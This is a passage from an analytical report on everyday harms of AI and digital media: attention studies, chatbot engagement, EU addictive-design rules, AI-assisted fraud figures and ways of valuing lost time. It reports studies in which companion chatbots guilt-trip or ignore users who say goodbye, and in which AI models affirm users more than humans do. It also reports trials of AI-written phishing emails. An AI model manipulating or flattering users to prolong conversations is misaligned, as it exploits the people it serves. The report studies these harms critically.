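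*Is There a Flynn Effect for Attention?* (Andrzejewski, Zeilinger and Pietschnig, 2024) compares results from more than 21,000 people who took the same attention test between 1990 and 2021. The test gives people about five minutes to cross out certain marked letters among similar ones as quickly as they can. Adults' performance improved moderately over those three decades. Children became faster but made more mistakes, so their overall performance changed little. Scores should have fallen if screens had seriously damaged concentration across whole populations.

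The test involves crossing out letters for five minutes, which is not much like reading a novel, and the data end before ChatGPT was released. But smartphones and social media spread during the second half of the period studied, and a general collapse in people's ability to concentrate should have affected the results at least slightly.

The closest experiments on AI itself are about learning. In a 2026 experiment that CFG describes, Shen and Tamkin had 52 software developers learn unfamiliar programming tools with or without an AI assistant. Those with the assistant scored about 50% on a quiz afterwards, against 67% for the others. Developers who asked the assistant for explanations did better than those who had it write the code. CFG also cites an essay-writing experiment in which people who had relied on AI from the start showed weaker brain connectivity in a final session where they had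 to write without it, but only 18 people took part in that session.

These are good reasons for a student not to let a chatbot do his homework, but they don't show that using one would make it harder for him to concentrate on other things. A developer who has AI solve a problem misses the practice but can still get it from the next one. Whether years of such choices would weaken his attention in general is an open question. Chalkidis and Søgaard's count of conference papers suggests that few machine-learning researchers are studying it.

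### Chatbots and companions

Unlike someone scrolling a feed, a chatbot user has to keep typing or talking. CFG mentions suggested prompts and follow-up questions, which make this easier because the user doesn't have to think of what to ask next. It also mentions a comparison in which leading AI models affirmed people's feelings and judgements about 45% more often than other humans did. Agreement is pleasant, so it may well prolong conversations, but to show harm, researchers would need to find that people talk for longer than they want or are worse off afterwards.

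The four-week experiment by Fang and colleagues was a collaboration between OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The researchers randomly assigned 981 adults to use ChatGPT through text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice. They also assigned each person to personal conversations, impersonal ones or a free choice of subject, which made nine groups of about 109 people. They measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

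The assigned conditions made little difference. The researchers asked participants to use the chatbot for at least five minutes a day, and average use was only slightly above that, so the trial was a weak test of what an hour a day would do. On average, participants ended the month a little less lonely but spending less time with other people. Because the trial had no group without a chatbot, it can't show whether ChatGPT caused either change.

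OpenAI's companion study of ordinary use analysed more than three million conversations and found that signs of emotional attachment were concentrated among a small number of users. Their troubles would be easy to miss in an average.

The evidence is stronger for companion apps, which simulate a friend or partner and whose makers have an obvious interest in keeping users talking. De Freitas and colleagues (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, examined 1,200 farewells on six popular apps. In roughly two out of five cases, the companion replied with emotional pressure, such as making the user feel guilty for leaving, hinting at a secret the user would miss, or ignoring the goodbye. One of the six apps, designed for well-being, never did this, so the technology doesn't make the behaviour unavoidable.

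The researchers then ran experiments with about 3,300 American adults, in which a chatbot answered a goodbye either neutrally or with one of these tactics. The most effective tactic led people to engage up to 14 times as much after saying goodbye, though from a low base, because few people say much after a polite farewell. Curiosity and anger, not enjoyment, explained the extra messages. This is about the clearest evidence that AI itself can keep people in a conversation they had decided to leave, even if most of them soon left anyway. The tactics also made people more likely to say they would stop using the app, so a company that uses them may lose customers even if its conversations last longer.

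In trials with 3,532 people, Kirk and colleagues varied the amount of relationship-seeking behavior in a chatbot. Their results, released in December 2025, showed that a moderate amount made the chatbot most appealing and led to the most attachment. A month of use brought no discernible benefit to users' psychological and social health.

### An old fear

Sceptics point out that people have said much the same about every new medium. In *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020), the psychologist Amy Orben cites an American paediatrician who concluded in 1941 that more than half of the children she had studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films. People now recommend radio to children who spend too long looking at screens. Orben argues that in each panic, politicians ask scientists for answers, the scientists start from nothing because the technology is new,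 and by the time they have decent evidence, the public is worried about something else.

The think tank ITIF (2026) similarly argues against Europe's proposed rules on addictive design. It notes that social media addiction isn't a recognised disorder and that the European Commission cited no clinical evidence that particular features cause addiction. It adds that books and television might also qualify as "addictive" if the word just means leading to excessive use.

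This is a strong argument against claims of ruined brains. Past predictions of that kind did not come true, and attention scores held up through the first decade or so of smartphones. The argument is much weaker against the claim about unwanted time. Allcott and colleagues compared what people did with what they chose when they could plan ahead, which didn't require diagnosing anyone with a disorder. A novel can also keep a reader up too late, but its publisher can't watch millions of readers and rewrite the next page to keep them up.

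CFG replies to sceptics that the evidence looks weak because researchers are using the wrong measure. Most studies rely on total screen time, which lumps together a teenager in distress and an adult looking up recipes, so the average effect will be small even if some people are badly affected. The platforms own the detailed records that could separate these cases, and they cite the inconclusive literature in court. CFG is right that small averages can't rule out serious harm to a minority, and it is reasonable to want access to the data. But its argument can't substitute for that data, because if every small effect is blamed on the measure, no result could ever support the sceptics.

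### Rules on addictive design

European regulators have acted while the dispute continues. In February 2026 the European Commission issued preliminary findings that TikTok's endless scroll, autoplay and personalised recommendations breached the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* that the Commission argued that constantly rewarding users with new clips could put them on "autopilot". The Commission issued further findings in July on protecting minors and in November on "rabbit holes", in which the feed keeps recommending similar videos about subjects such as sadness or body image. Isola (2026) explains in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* that the November case rests on a duty to assess and reduce risks, so the Commission doesn't have to prove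 that the feed harmed a particular person.

All three findings are preliminary, and TikTok has called the first "categorically false and entirely meritless". The maximum fine is 6% of the global turnover of ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, or about $11 billion if turnover reached the $186 billion that ByteDance reportedly hoped for in 2025.

The Digital Services Act doesn't mention addictive design by name. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026), in *From Buzzword to Legal Category*, note that the term first appears in the operative provisions of an EU legislative text in two new proposals, the KIDS Act and the Digital Fairness Act. The Commission published the proposed Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. The European Parliament and the member states' governments still have to take positions on it, and it would apply only 12 months after entering into force, according to EU Internet Law &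 Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026).

Consumer law protects people when they make a "transactional decision", which usually means buying something. The draft makes clear that continuing to use a service also counts, as Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*. A company that tricks someone into watching another half hour of free videos could therefore be treating a consumer unfairly even though she hasn't spent any money. The American laws on frontier AI, by contrast, don't obviously cover lost time.

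Article 17 of the draft covers autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, streaks that reward daily use, and some interactions with AI. It would mostly require companies to let users switch such features off. The test in *Digital Fairness Act* (Stanciuc, 2026) is whether a feature is designed to encourage compulsive use, or whether the company could reasonably have foreseen that it would.

The Commission considered having these features off by default but decided against it, partly because it worried about disrupting business models and the consumer's experience. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, objects that an off switch leaves users to disable the features themselves. She is a policy adviser at European Digital Rights, a campaign group, and fears a repeat of cookie banners, which companies made so tedious to refuse that people blamed the law. Among respondents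 to the Commission's consultation who supported EU action on addictive design, 58% preferred that users opt in.

The choice of default could matter more than anything else in the article. If only one person in ten changes the setting, an off switch stops autoplay for 10% of users, while a default of "off" stops it for 90%. The American experiment gives some support to the Commission's milder option, since a voluntary tool reduced use by 16%. But the participants had joined a study of their phone use, and the researchers gave them the tool. People who have to find the setting deep in a menu are much less likely to use it. A default of "off" would inconvenience people who like autoplay, but they would only have to turn it on once.

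The Commission's impact assessment estimates that the measures could prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers a year, including the value of lost time. That is roughly €30 for each of about 450 million Europeans. Most of the proposal deals with other problems, such as subscription traps and misleading prices, so the estimate doesn't show how much time an off switch for feeds would save. *EU to make addictive app features easier to switch off* (Kitson, 2026) cites a figure of €10.3 billion a year for consumers' losses to problematic digital practices. This is less than the harm the measures could supposedly prevent, so the two totals must count different things and are hard to compare.

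American rules on companion chatbots rely on reminders. California's law, in effect since January 2026, requires companies to remind users they know are minors, at least every three hours, that they are talking to a machine and should take a break. New York requires a similar reminder for users of any age that the companion isn't human. People in the OpenAI and MIT trial averaged five minutes a day, which would take more than a month to add up to three hours, so these reminders can reach only the heaviest users. That may be sensible, since emotional use seems to be concentrated among a small share of users.

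A reminder every three hours does not stop a companion chatbot from pleading with a user who tries to leave after ten minutes. The European draft might, because it would prohibit interfaces that manipulate consumers and ban outright repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision. If staying in a conversation is a transactional decision, a guilt-tripping reply to "goodbye" looks like an attempt to reverse one. Before the text becomes law, legislators could still settle whether a chatbot's words count as part of its interface.

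## Small-scale fraud

AI makes several parts of fraud cheaper, and in small trials people fell for AI-written scam emails about as often as for those written by human experts. Official figures can't show how much fraud AI causes, because they depend on whether victims mention AI. In those figures, a few very large losses make up most of the money lost. Small frauds look more serious if one counts the people and hours involved. The evidence on defences is patchy, and most of it concerns large payments.

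### Which costs AI lowers

A scammer has to write a message in the victim's language, pass as someone the victim trusts and perhaps support the story with documents. Many scams also need weeks of conversation. AI can make each of these tasks easier. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) describes official-sounding emails in a chief executive's name, cloned voices of relatives in distress and invented social media profiles. In investment scams, AI lets criminals quickly generate thousands of conversations that look different to each target.

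Making it cheaper to talk to targets could do the most to spread small frauds. Long scams need a lot of labour, and according to the FBI, criminal groups in Southeast Asia use victims of human trafficking to run many of the cryptocurrency scams aimed at Americans. If a scammer pays someone $2 an hour to chat with each target for 20 hours, each target costs him $40. If he takes $400 from each victim, he needs to defraud one target in ten to break even. If a chatbot does the same work for 50 cents, he needs only one in 800, so he can profit from spending weeks on people who have only $400 to lose.

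AI helps scammers less with collecting money than with writing messages. They still need a bank account, a cryptocurrency wallet or a supply of gift cards that nobody can trace to them. If getting these is the hard part, AI-written messages will increase the number of attempts much more than the number of victims.

### What the FBI and the FTC recorded

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, with losses of $20.9 billion. It labelled 22,364 of them as related to AI, with losses of $893 million, or about 4% of the total. Investment scams accounted for $632 million of the AI-related losses, while "distress" scams, in which a caller may imitate a relative's voice, cost victims a little over $5 million.

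The label means only that the complaint mentions AI. It misses victims who never realised that a chatbot had written to them, and the FBI says there are many such people among those who lost more than $8 billion to investment scams of all kinds. But it can also include scams that only claimed to use AI. Someone who lost his savings to a fake "AI trading system" would probably mention AI even if a person had written every message. So the true share could be higher or lower than 4%. The FBI first tracked AI in 2025, so there is no trend to examine.

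These were not small frauds on average. The mean loss per AI complaint was about $40,000, nearly twice the mean for all complaints.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, runs a larger database. *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026), the FTC's testimony to Congress, gives 3 million fraud reports and $15.9 billion in losses for 2025, up from 2.6 million reports and more than $12 billion in 2024. The FBI contributes some of its complaints to this database, so adding the two agencies' totals would count some losses twice.

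The median loss was $414, down from $498 the year before, according to Experian's *U.S. Fraud and Identity Theft Losses Topped $15.8 Billion In 2025*, which draws on FTC data. The median must leave out people who lost nothing, since they file so many of the reports. It also varies enormously by type of fraud:

| Type of fraud, 2025 | Reports | Median loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imposters | 1,005,012 | $700 | $3.51 billion |
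| Online shopping and negative reviews | 419,098 | $117 | $446 million |
| Business and job opportunities | 157,841 | $2,008 | $907 million |
| Investments | 143,918 | $10,400 | $7.93 billion |

Online shopping fraud best fits the definition of an everyday harm. It led to almost three times as many reports as investment fraud but about one-eighteenth of the losses.

### Correcting for fraud that nobody reports

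Most scam victims don't report the scam to the federal government. Gallup's *Americans Lost an Estimated $68 Billion to Scams in 2025* (2026), a survey of more than 5,100 adults, found that 79% of victims told somebody, usually a bank or payment platform, but only 13% of scams were reported to the FTC or federal law enforcement. Among victims who made no formal report, 75% didn't think reporting would help them get their money back, and 58% said not knowing where to report was a factor.

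To estimate the full cost, researchers divide reported losses by the share of losses they think people report. The FTC's *Protecting Older Consumers 2024–2025* (2025) takes its shares from a study that compared the customer records of companies the agency had sued with the complaints it had received about them. About 2.0% of victims had complained in cases with average losses under $1,000, and 6.7% in cases with higher average losses. For 2024 this gives

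$154 million ÷ 0.02 = $7.7 billion for losses under $1,000

$12.6 billion ÷ 0.067 ≈ $188 billion for losses of $1,000 or more

The total is $195.9 billion, allowing for rounding. Nearly all of it depends on the 6.7% reporting rate, which comes from a study of nine cases, none with an average loss of $10,000 or more. Someone who lost $200,000 is probably much more likely to complain than someone who lost $2,000. The FTC therefore also made a very cautious estimate of $31.3 billion, which assumes that everyone who lost at least $10,000 reported it.

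The Consumer Federation of America's *The Scam Economy* (2026), in an update published in July, uses one reporting rate for everything. A government survey from 2017 found that about 14% of victims of financial fraud report it to law enforcement. Dividing by 14% is roughly the same as multiplying by 7.1, so the estimate for 2025 is

$20.877 billion × 7.1 ≈ $148.2 billion

This includes crimes such as ransomware and data breaches. For online scams alone, the figure is $125.6 billion.

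The federation calls its multiplier of 7.1 conservative, because some studies find reporting rates of only 4% or 5%. But the multiplier is based on the 14% of victims who report, so it overstates total losses if people with large losses report more often. Gallup's figures suggest that they do. Only 13% of scams were reported to federal authorities, yet the FTC's $15.9 billion is about 23% of the $68 billion that Gallup estimates. However, some of the 14% presumably reported to their local police and never contacted the FBI, which would make the multiplier too low.

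The Consumer Federation of America applies the same multiplier to the FBI's AI complaints and estimates losses of $6.3 billion. The multiplier accounts for victims who reported nothing, but not for those who reported a scam without realising that AI was involved. The $6.3 billion is already included in the federation's total, because the FBI attaches the AI label to complaints it has already counted. However, the federation wrote in its press release *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) that AI-enabled fraud "added another $6.3 billion".

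Surveys don't rely on victims to report fraud, but a few people with large losses can strongly affect their estimates. About 5.8% of Gallup's sample, or 300 people, were victims in 2025. To estimate the national total, Gallup multiplied their mean loss, about $4,500, by 15 million victims. One more respondent with a loss of $1 million would have added about $50 billion to that total, unless Gallup limits the effect of extreme answers. Estimates also depend on how a survey defines fraud. The Aspen Institute's *A Pervasive Threat* (2025) reports that 33% of adults experienced a scam in a single year, more than five times Gallup's share, but its estimate of total losses is lower.

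| Estimate | Year | Method | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC, cautious | 2024 | Reports, assuming that all losses of $10,000 or more are reported | $31.3 billion |
| Aspen Institute | 2024 | Survey, counting only losses that nobody refunded | At least $42.7 billion |
| FTC, high | 2024 | Reports, assuming reporting rates of 2.0% and 6.7% | $195.9 billion |
| Gallup | 2025 | Survey | $68 billion |
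| Consumer Federation of America | 2025 | Reports, assuming a reporting rate of 14% | $148.2 billion |

All of these are estimates of fraud in general, so none of them shows how much of the loss AI caused.

### Whether small frauds are the problem

Large frauds account for most of the money that people report losing. In 2024, only 13% of people who told the FTC about a loss had lost $10,000 or more, but their losses made up 93% of the total. Losses under $1,000 came to $154 million, or about 1.2% of the total.

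Reports of large losses have also grown faster than reports of small ones. Between 2020 and 2024, the number of people aged 60 and over who reported losing more than $100,000 rose from 1,136 to 5,125, while the number who reported losing less than $10,000 rose 39%, from 60,930 to 84,776. If cheap AI had caused a boom in petty fraud, reports of small losses should have grown more, although victims may not bother to report them.

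The financial case for taking small frauds seriously depends on how many people with large losses don't report them, which nobody has measured well. In the FTC's cautious estimate, losses under $10,000 make up about $19.5 billion of the $31.3 billion total, or 62%. In its high estimate, they come to the same amount but make up only 10% of the total.

The case is stronger when measured by the number of people affected and the time they lose. Roughly four in five people who reported an imposter scam to the FTC in 2025 had lost no money, according to Quartz (2026). They still had to read the message or take the call, decide whether it was genuine, and perhaps ring their bank. In AP-NORC's national poll, *Fifty-eight percent of adults report receiving scam attempts daily* (2026), messages about package deliveries, banks, loans and credit cards were among the most common types. Gallup's figure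 for adults targeted daily is lower, at 41%, perhaps because AP-NORC also asked about suspicious advertisements.

If 58% of American adults, or about 150 million people, each spend ten seconds a day on suspected scams, together they lose about 150 million hours a year. Scammers gain nothing from most of that time, so victims can lose far more than scammers gain. AI accounts for only part of that time.

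People also lose trust. Many victims told Gallup that the scam had affected their trust in online services, financial systems or digital communications. Some caution is useful, but a person who ignores every call from her bank will also miss genuine fraud warnings. Claims Journal's *Americans Are Inundated With Scams. Why Do So Few Victims Report Them?* (2026) describes the daily screening for scams as an obstacle course.

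Even a modest loss can cause hardship. The median loss in Gallup's survey was $500, yet 46% of victims said the scam had caused their household moderate or severe financial hardship, rising to 58% among those in households earning less than $80,000 a year. Lower-income adults were also more likely to be victims. The survey's funders include banks, telecommunications companies and Meta, which have an interest in who gets blamed for scams, but that wouldn't obviously affect answers about hardship.

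Scams may also have become more successful. According to an FTC announcement, 38% of people who reported a fraud in 2024 had lost money, up from 27% in 2023, while the number of reports stayed about the same. Better AI-written messages could have caused this change, but so could fewer people reporting scams that failed.

### Trials of AI-written phishing

A phishing message is meant to trick people into opening a harmful link or giving away information such as a password. Controlled trials can show whether AI makes these messages more effective.

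*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 101 volunteers were sent emails. Generic phishing emails got 12% of recipients to click a link. Personalised emails got 54% to click, whether human experts wrote them or AI produced them without human help. When a person checked and adjusted the AI's work, the rate was 56%.

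With about 25 people in each group, the margin of error on the 54% is roughly 20 percentage points either way. The trial is good evidence that a personalised AI email works better than a generic one, but it is too small to show that AI and experts are equally good. AI had still improved since an earlier study of 112 people by Heiding and colleagues, in which 30% to 44% of recipients clicked on emails written by GPT-4 alone, compared with 69% to 79% for emails that people wrote using expert rules.

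The rates were much lower in a 2025 test that Heiding ran with Reuters, in which about 11% of 108 older volunteers clicked on chatbot-written emails. But even an 11% click rate would be very profitable for a scammer who can send a million emails. The test had no comparison group that was sent emails written by human scammers, so it doesn't show what AI added.

Clicking a link also doesn't mean losing money. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel et al., 2025) came closer to testing a real romance scam by having 22 people chat for a week with both a human and an AI partner. At the end, 46% complied with a harmless request from the AI, compared with 18% for the human. The difference is about six people, so larger trials could easily change the result. Still, the study suggests that a chatbot can keep up the long conversations that scammers now pay or force people to have.

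None of these trials measures how often AI-written scams succeed outside a study, where filters stop many emails and banks block some payments. They support the claim that AI lowers the cost of producing a convincing message, but they don't show how much more money people lose as a result.

### Forged receipts, refund claims and insurance photographs

AI also helps ordinary customers and employees cheat companies. Faking a restaurant receipt for an expense claim used to take some skill with editing software, but an image generator can now produce a creased one with a plausible restaurant name. Businesses are also the usual victims when people use bots to collect royalties on AI-made music. Honest customers and colleagues may later face higher prices or stricter checks.

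Wired reported a typical case from China in 2025. A customer who had bought live crabs online sent the seller videos of dead ones and got a refund of 195 yuan, about $27. The seller, whose family had farmed crabs for decades, noticed that the sexes changed between videos and that one crab had nine legs. The police found that the videos were fake and detained the buyer for eight days. Few sellers would go to such trouble over $27, and fewer will spot fakes as image generators stop making such visible mistakes.

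Most figures on this kind of fraud come from companies that sell tools for detecting it. AppZen, which sells software for auditing expenses, said fake receipts made with AI were about 14% of the fraudulent documents it found in September 2025, compared with none a year earlier. Forter, which sells fraud prevention to online shops, estimated that the use of AI-altered images in refund claims rose by more than 15% during 2025.

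These vendors profit from alarm. AppZen's 14% is a share of fraudulent documents, not of all receipts. If one receipt in 100 were fraudulent, about one in 700 would be an AI fake. Some employees who submitted these would otherwise have altered a real receipt by hand, so the increase in fraud could be smaller still. However, the figures cover only the fakes that the software caught.

Insurers face the same problem with photographs of damage. Allianz's British business said that cases involving altered images, videos or documents rose by 300% between 2021–22 and 2022–23, but didn't say how many cases it started with. Many were simple edits, such as adding a dent to a picture of a real van. An insurer can send an inspector, but a visit that costs $150 makes little sense for a $200 claim. The insurer can also ask customers to take photographs through its own app, which makes it harder to submit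 an image made elsewhere and takes honest customers only a few minutes.

### Defences and how well they work

In the United States, banks generally have to refund electronic payments that a customer didn't authorise, but not payments that a scammer tricked her into making. Two-thirds of the victims in Gallup's survey recovered none of their money.

Britain has gone further by requiring banks and other payment firms, since October 2024, to refund most people who were tricked into sending a domestic bank transfer, up to £85,000 per claim. The sender's and recipient's firms each pay half, which gives the recipient's firm a reason to close accounts that scammers use. In the early months, victims got back close to 90% of the money the rules covered, according to the Payment Systems Regulator.

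The rules have clearly helped victims, but there is less evidence that they reduce fraud. The trade body UK Finance reported that losses to this type of scam were 12% higher in the first half of 2025 than a year earlier. Losses might have risen more without the rules, and new scam methods could also explain the increase. The rules also let a bank deduct up to £100 from each refund unless the customer is vulnerable, so someone who loses £90 can get nothing back.

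American agencies concentrate on stopping payments. If a victim reports a bank transfer quickly enough, an FBI team can ask the receiving bank to freeze it. In three examples from the FTC, banks froze the full amounts of $49,500, $50,000 and $75,000. The team makes phone calls to save sums of this size, and is unlikely to do so for $414. The FBI also says that Operation Level Up, which counters cryptocurrency investment scams, has reduced potential losses by more than $500 million since 2024. That figure is the agency's estimate of what people would otherwise have lost, which nobody can observe directly.

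For smaller frauds, going after the businesses that scammers share makes more sense than going after each scammer. The FTC finds cases against foreign scammers slow and expensive, so it also pursues companies that process their payments or connect their calls. One payment company, Paddle, agreed to pay $5 million and stop processing payments for telemarketers who sell technical support. Cutting off one such company can stop thousands of thefts too small to investigate separately. But scammers can look for another processor, and the FTC doesn't say how many thefts the settlement prevented.

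Social media companies could also stop more scams before anyone sees them. In 2025, Americans reported losing over $2 billion to scams that began on social media. The Consumer Federation of America, which is suing Meta over scam advertisements, cites a Reuters investigation of internal documents in which Meta projected that about 10% of its 2024 revenue would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. Meta would lose money by removing those advertisements. The proposed SCAM Act would require platforms to verify advertisers. This would not stop scams sent by private message, and it would add some work for honest businesses.

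At least 13 federal agencies work against scams, mostly independently, according to *Government-wide Strategy Expeditiously Needed to Counter Scams* (2026), a report by GAO, which audits the government for Congress. A single place to report fraud would at least help the 65% of adults in Gallup's survey who wouldn't know where to report a $5,000 scam.

AI can also help people detect fraud. In the 2024 phishing study, a language model identified well over 90% of the phishing emails it examined, with few false alarms. The US Treasury said machine learning had helped it recover $1 billion from cheque fraud in the 2024 fiscal year. Both results are encouraging, though the study used a small set of emails and the Treasury didn't compare its result with what its staff would have recovered without the new tools.

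Even a good fraud detector can waste a lot of time when fraud is rare. Suppose a bank handles a million payments a day, of which 100 are fraudulent. A system that catches 90 of the frauds but wrongly stops 1% of the honest payments would delay about 10,000 honest payments a day, or about 111 for every fraud it prevents. Customers might accept such delays on $10,000 payments, but probably not on $40 ones.

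## Measuring everyday harms in common units

A common scale makes it easier to compare ten minutes on hold with a bank, a $27 refund for crabs falsely reported dead, and a bus ride wasted on flood videos. Analysts mostly use hours, dollars or points of life satisfaction. Dollars are the most practical because they can cover both stolen money and lost time, but a dollar total can hide who bore the losses and can even show a benefit when people are worse off. For many everyday harms from AI, the choice of unit matters less than the lack of data on how much time people lose and how much of that loss AI caused.

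### What an hour is worth

Interviewers for the American Time Use Survey ask people to go through the previous day from 4 a.m. and say what they were mainly doing. This works well for sleep, cooking and television, but badly for everyday harms. Few people would mention the ten seconds they spent on a fake delivery text. Interviewers would record the office worker's morning with the supplier report as work, and her forty minutes of videos on the bus as travel.

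Researchers usually multiply the number of events by a guess at the time each one takes, then convert the hours into dollars. *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley, 2026) gives the rates that the US Department of Health and Human Services uses to assess new rules. The department values an hour of unpaid time at $20.27, which is the median hourly wage of $24.43 minus about 17% in tax. The idea is that people give up free time to earn their take-home pay, so this pay is a rough guide to what free time is worth to them. For time at work, the default is twice the pre-tax wage, to cover benefits and overheads.

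By the unpaid rate, a fake text that takes ten seconds from each of 100 million people costs them about $5.6 million.

Transport officials value some hours of a traveller's time more highly than others. The US Department of Transportation issued its first guidance on valuing travel time in 1997, setting the value as a percentage of hourly income that varied with the purpose, mode and distance of the trip. Caltrans, California's transport department, lists the current federal values, under which an hour spent waiting counts as much as two hours spent travelling.

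| One hour of | Value |
|---|---|
| Unpaid time | $20.27 |
| Local personal travel | $21.80 |
| Personal travel between cities | $28.20 |
| Waiting, on a local trip | $43.60 |
| Work, for an employee on the median wage | $48.86 |
| Waking life lost through early death | about $105 |

To value lost life, Kearsley starts with the $14.1 million that the health department assigns to preventing one death, a figure based on what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk. Kearsley divides this by 23.1, the number of years a 40-year-old can expect to live once future years are discounted at 3%, to get $611,000 a year. That is about $105 per waking hour, assuming 16 waking hours a day. With a 7% discount rate, the hourly value would be about $176.

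An hour of life is worth several times an hour of free time because someone who loses one hour can give up whatever matters least to her that day, while someone who dies also loses the hours she values most. This is a good reason to distrust claims that a nuisance has wasted some number of "lifetimes". The 278,000 hours that 100 million people lose to the fake text are more than the waking hours an average 40-year-old has left, but at official values the loss is worth only about 40% as much as preventing one death.

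An hour of drudgery can be worse than the loss of an hour's leisure, because the person loses the leisure and also has to do something unpleasant. Regretted scrolling is usually a smaller loss, because the person gets some enjoyment from it. Suppose the worker would have valued an hour with a novel at $20 and got $14 worth of amusement from an hour of videos. She lost $6 an hour for only the 12 or so minutes she regrets, or about $1.20. Valuing all forty minutes of scrolling at the official rate gives $13.51, more than ten times as much.

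Valuing each person's free time at their own wage also raises a question of fairness, because a lawyer's wasted evening would count for about three times as much as the median worker's. The health department avoids this by using one default rate for everyone's unpaid time.

### Spam as a template

Email spam is a useful precedent for AI slop because both cost the sender little and the recipients a lot. *The Economics of Spam* (Rao and Reiley, 2012) estimated that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year. Spammers and the merchants who advertised through them took in about $200 million worldwide. Rao and Reiley call the ratio of cost to revenue the "externality ratio" and put it at around 100 to 1.

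Most of the cost was recipients' time. They allowed five seconds for each message that got past the filters, and $25 for each hour, according to Digitopoly's *Is SPAM a public policy problem?* (2012), a commentary by an economist who had discussed the paper at a conference. The arithmetic is roughly

5 seconds × $25 an hour ≈ 3.5 cents per message

3.5 cents × 400 billion messages a year ≈ $14 billion

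The commentator asked other people and concluded that one second was more realistic, which cuts the $14 billion to $2.8 billion. He also doubted the other main item, $6.5 billion for anti-spam technology, because that figure leaves out the benefits to the security firms that sell it. Even at one second per message, the total would be $9.3 billion and the ratio of costs to revenue about 46 to 1. The original ratio may also be too low in one respect, since it compares one country's costs with worldwide revenue.

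A high ratio of harm to benefit means that society would lose little by stopping an activity, but the total harm may still be small. Driving has a much lower ratio than spam because drivers benefit so much from it.

The same method gives very different ratios of loss to gain for different everyday harms from AI. For the scammer who makes $200 from every 100,000 texts, the ratio is 28 to 1 if each text takes ten seconds of a recipient's time, and below 3 to 1 if it takes one second. For the employee who saves two hours with a chatbot but leaves a colleague with three hours of repairs, it is 1.5 to 1. Slightly better habits would turn the employee's net loss into a gain, but no plausible change to scam texts would make them worth the recipients' time.

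Rao and Reiley's method is harder to apply to AI slop in a feed than to spam. Hardly anyone wants spam, but some viewers enjoy AI-generated animal videos, so not all of their viewing time is wasted. The revenue is also harder to interpret, because an advertiser who pays to appear beside a slop video might otherwise have paid to appear beside a better one. To use the method, researchers would need to know how much of the viewing people regretted and what they would have watched instead.

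Multiplying a small harm into a large total also fails when people change their behaviour. Rao and Reiley calculated that without investment in filters, people would get 100 times as much spam, at a cost of more than $1 trillion. They warned readers not to take this literally, because most people would have stopped using email first. The Digitopoly commentary sensibly suggests treating the cost of spam as the price of an inbox that strangers can write to. Counting wasted seconds leaves out that benefit.

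Dollar totals can also combine different kinds of loss. Groundwork Collaborative's *ICYMI*, from an American advocacy group, puts the cost of the "annoyance economy" at $165 billion a year "in wasted time and effort", but $90 billion of this is junk fees. When a hotel guest pays a $10 junk fee, the hotel gains the $10 she loses, whereas nobody gains the time she spends deleting robocalls. For health care, Fortune (2026) reports that the researchers used studies of how long people spend on hold and valued those hours at over $21.6 billion. Fraud resembles junk fees in that the thief keeps the money. There are good reasons to count the victim's loss in full anyway, but an estimate should list stolen money and wasted time separately so that readers can decide how to count them.

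### Asking people what they would accept

Willingness to accept is the amount people say they would need to be paid to give something up, so researchers don't have to guess what an hour is worth. But people may not know the right price. *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment in which randomly chosen Facebook users deactivated their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. They spent less time online and more time watching television alone and seeing friends and family. They knew less about the news, held less polarised political views and reported greater well-being.

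After four weeks without Facebook, participants used it less than the comparison group and valued it less. Their earlier valuations therefore probably reflected habit, or a mistaken idea of what life without it would be like. Allcott and colleagues conclude that the usual measures may overstate what users gain.

A price can also have the wrong sign. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, discussed earlier, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) asked American students to put a price on leaving TikTok or Instagram for four weeks under different conditions. To encourage honest answers, they told students that a computer might later make them a random offer, which would take effect only if their answers implied they would accept it. A student who exaggerated her price risked missing a payment she would have accepted.

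The results below come from *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026), a summary for policymakers. "Everyone" means all participating students at the same university.

| Who leaves for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Only the user | Wants $55 | Wants $47 |
| The user, after everyone else has had an offer to leave | Wants $39 | Wants $37 |
| Everyone, according to users | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |
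| Everyone, according to users and non-users | Would pay $43 | Would pay $9 |

So the average TikTok user wanted $55 to leave alone, but would have paid $24 for everyone to leave together. The two answers are consistent if being left out is unpleasant:

value of using the app = value of the app's existence − value of being left out

$55 = −$24 − (−$79)

On these figures, being the only one without TikTok is $79 worse for the average user than having no TikTok on campus. She uses it to avoid that loss. A survey with only the first question would show her as $55 better off. If other people's use helped non-users instead, the same survey would understate the benefit.

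Among Instagram users who wished that their whole network could leave, 76% gave fear of missing out as their main reason for staying, compared with 40% for TikTok. The students might have disliked technology companies or seeing other people on their phones, so Bursztyn and colleagues repeated the experiment with map apps, which nobody feels left out for not having. The value of everyone keeping the map apps was lower than the usual measure suggested, but still large and positive.

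The exact sums are less certain than the pattern. Only about half of the students who started the surveys agreed to take part in the deactivation study, and they may have been unusually keen on a break. Participants also thought the campus-wide Instagram break had only a 45% chance of going ahead. The sums apply to a month's break rather than to abolition, and while 60% of TikTok users would have paid for the break, only 33% said they would rather live in a world without TikTok.

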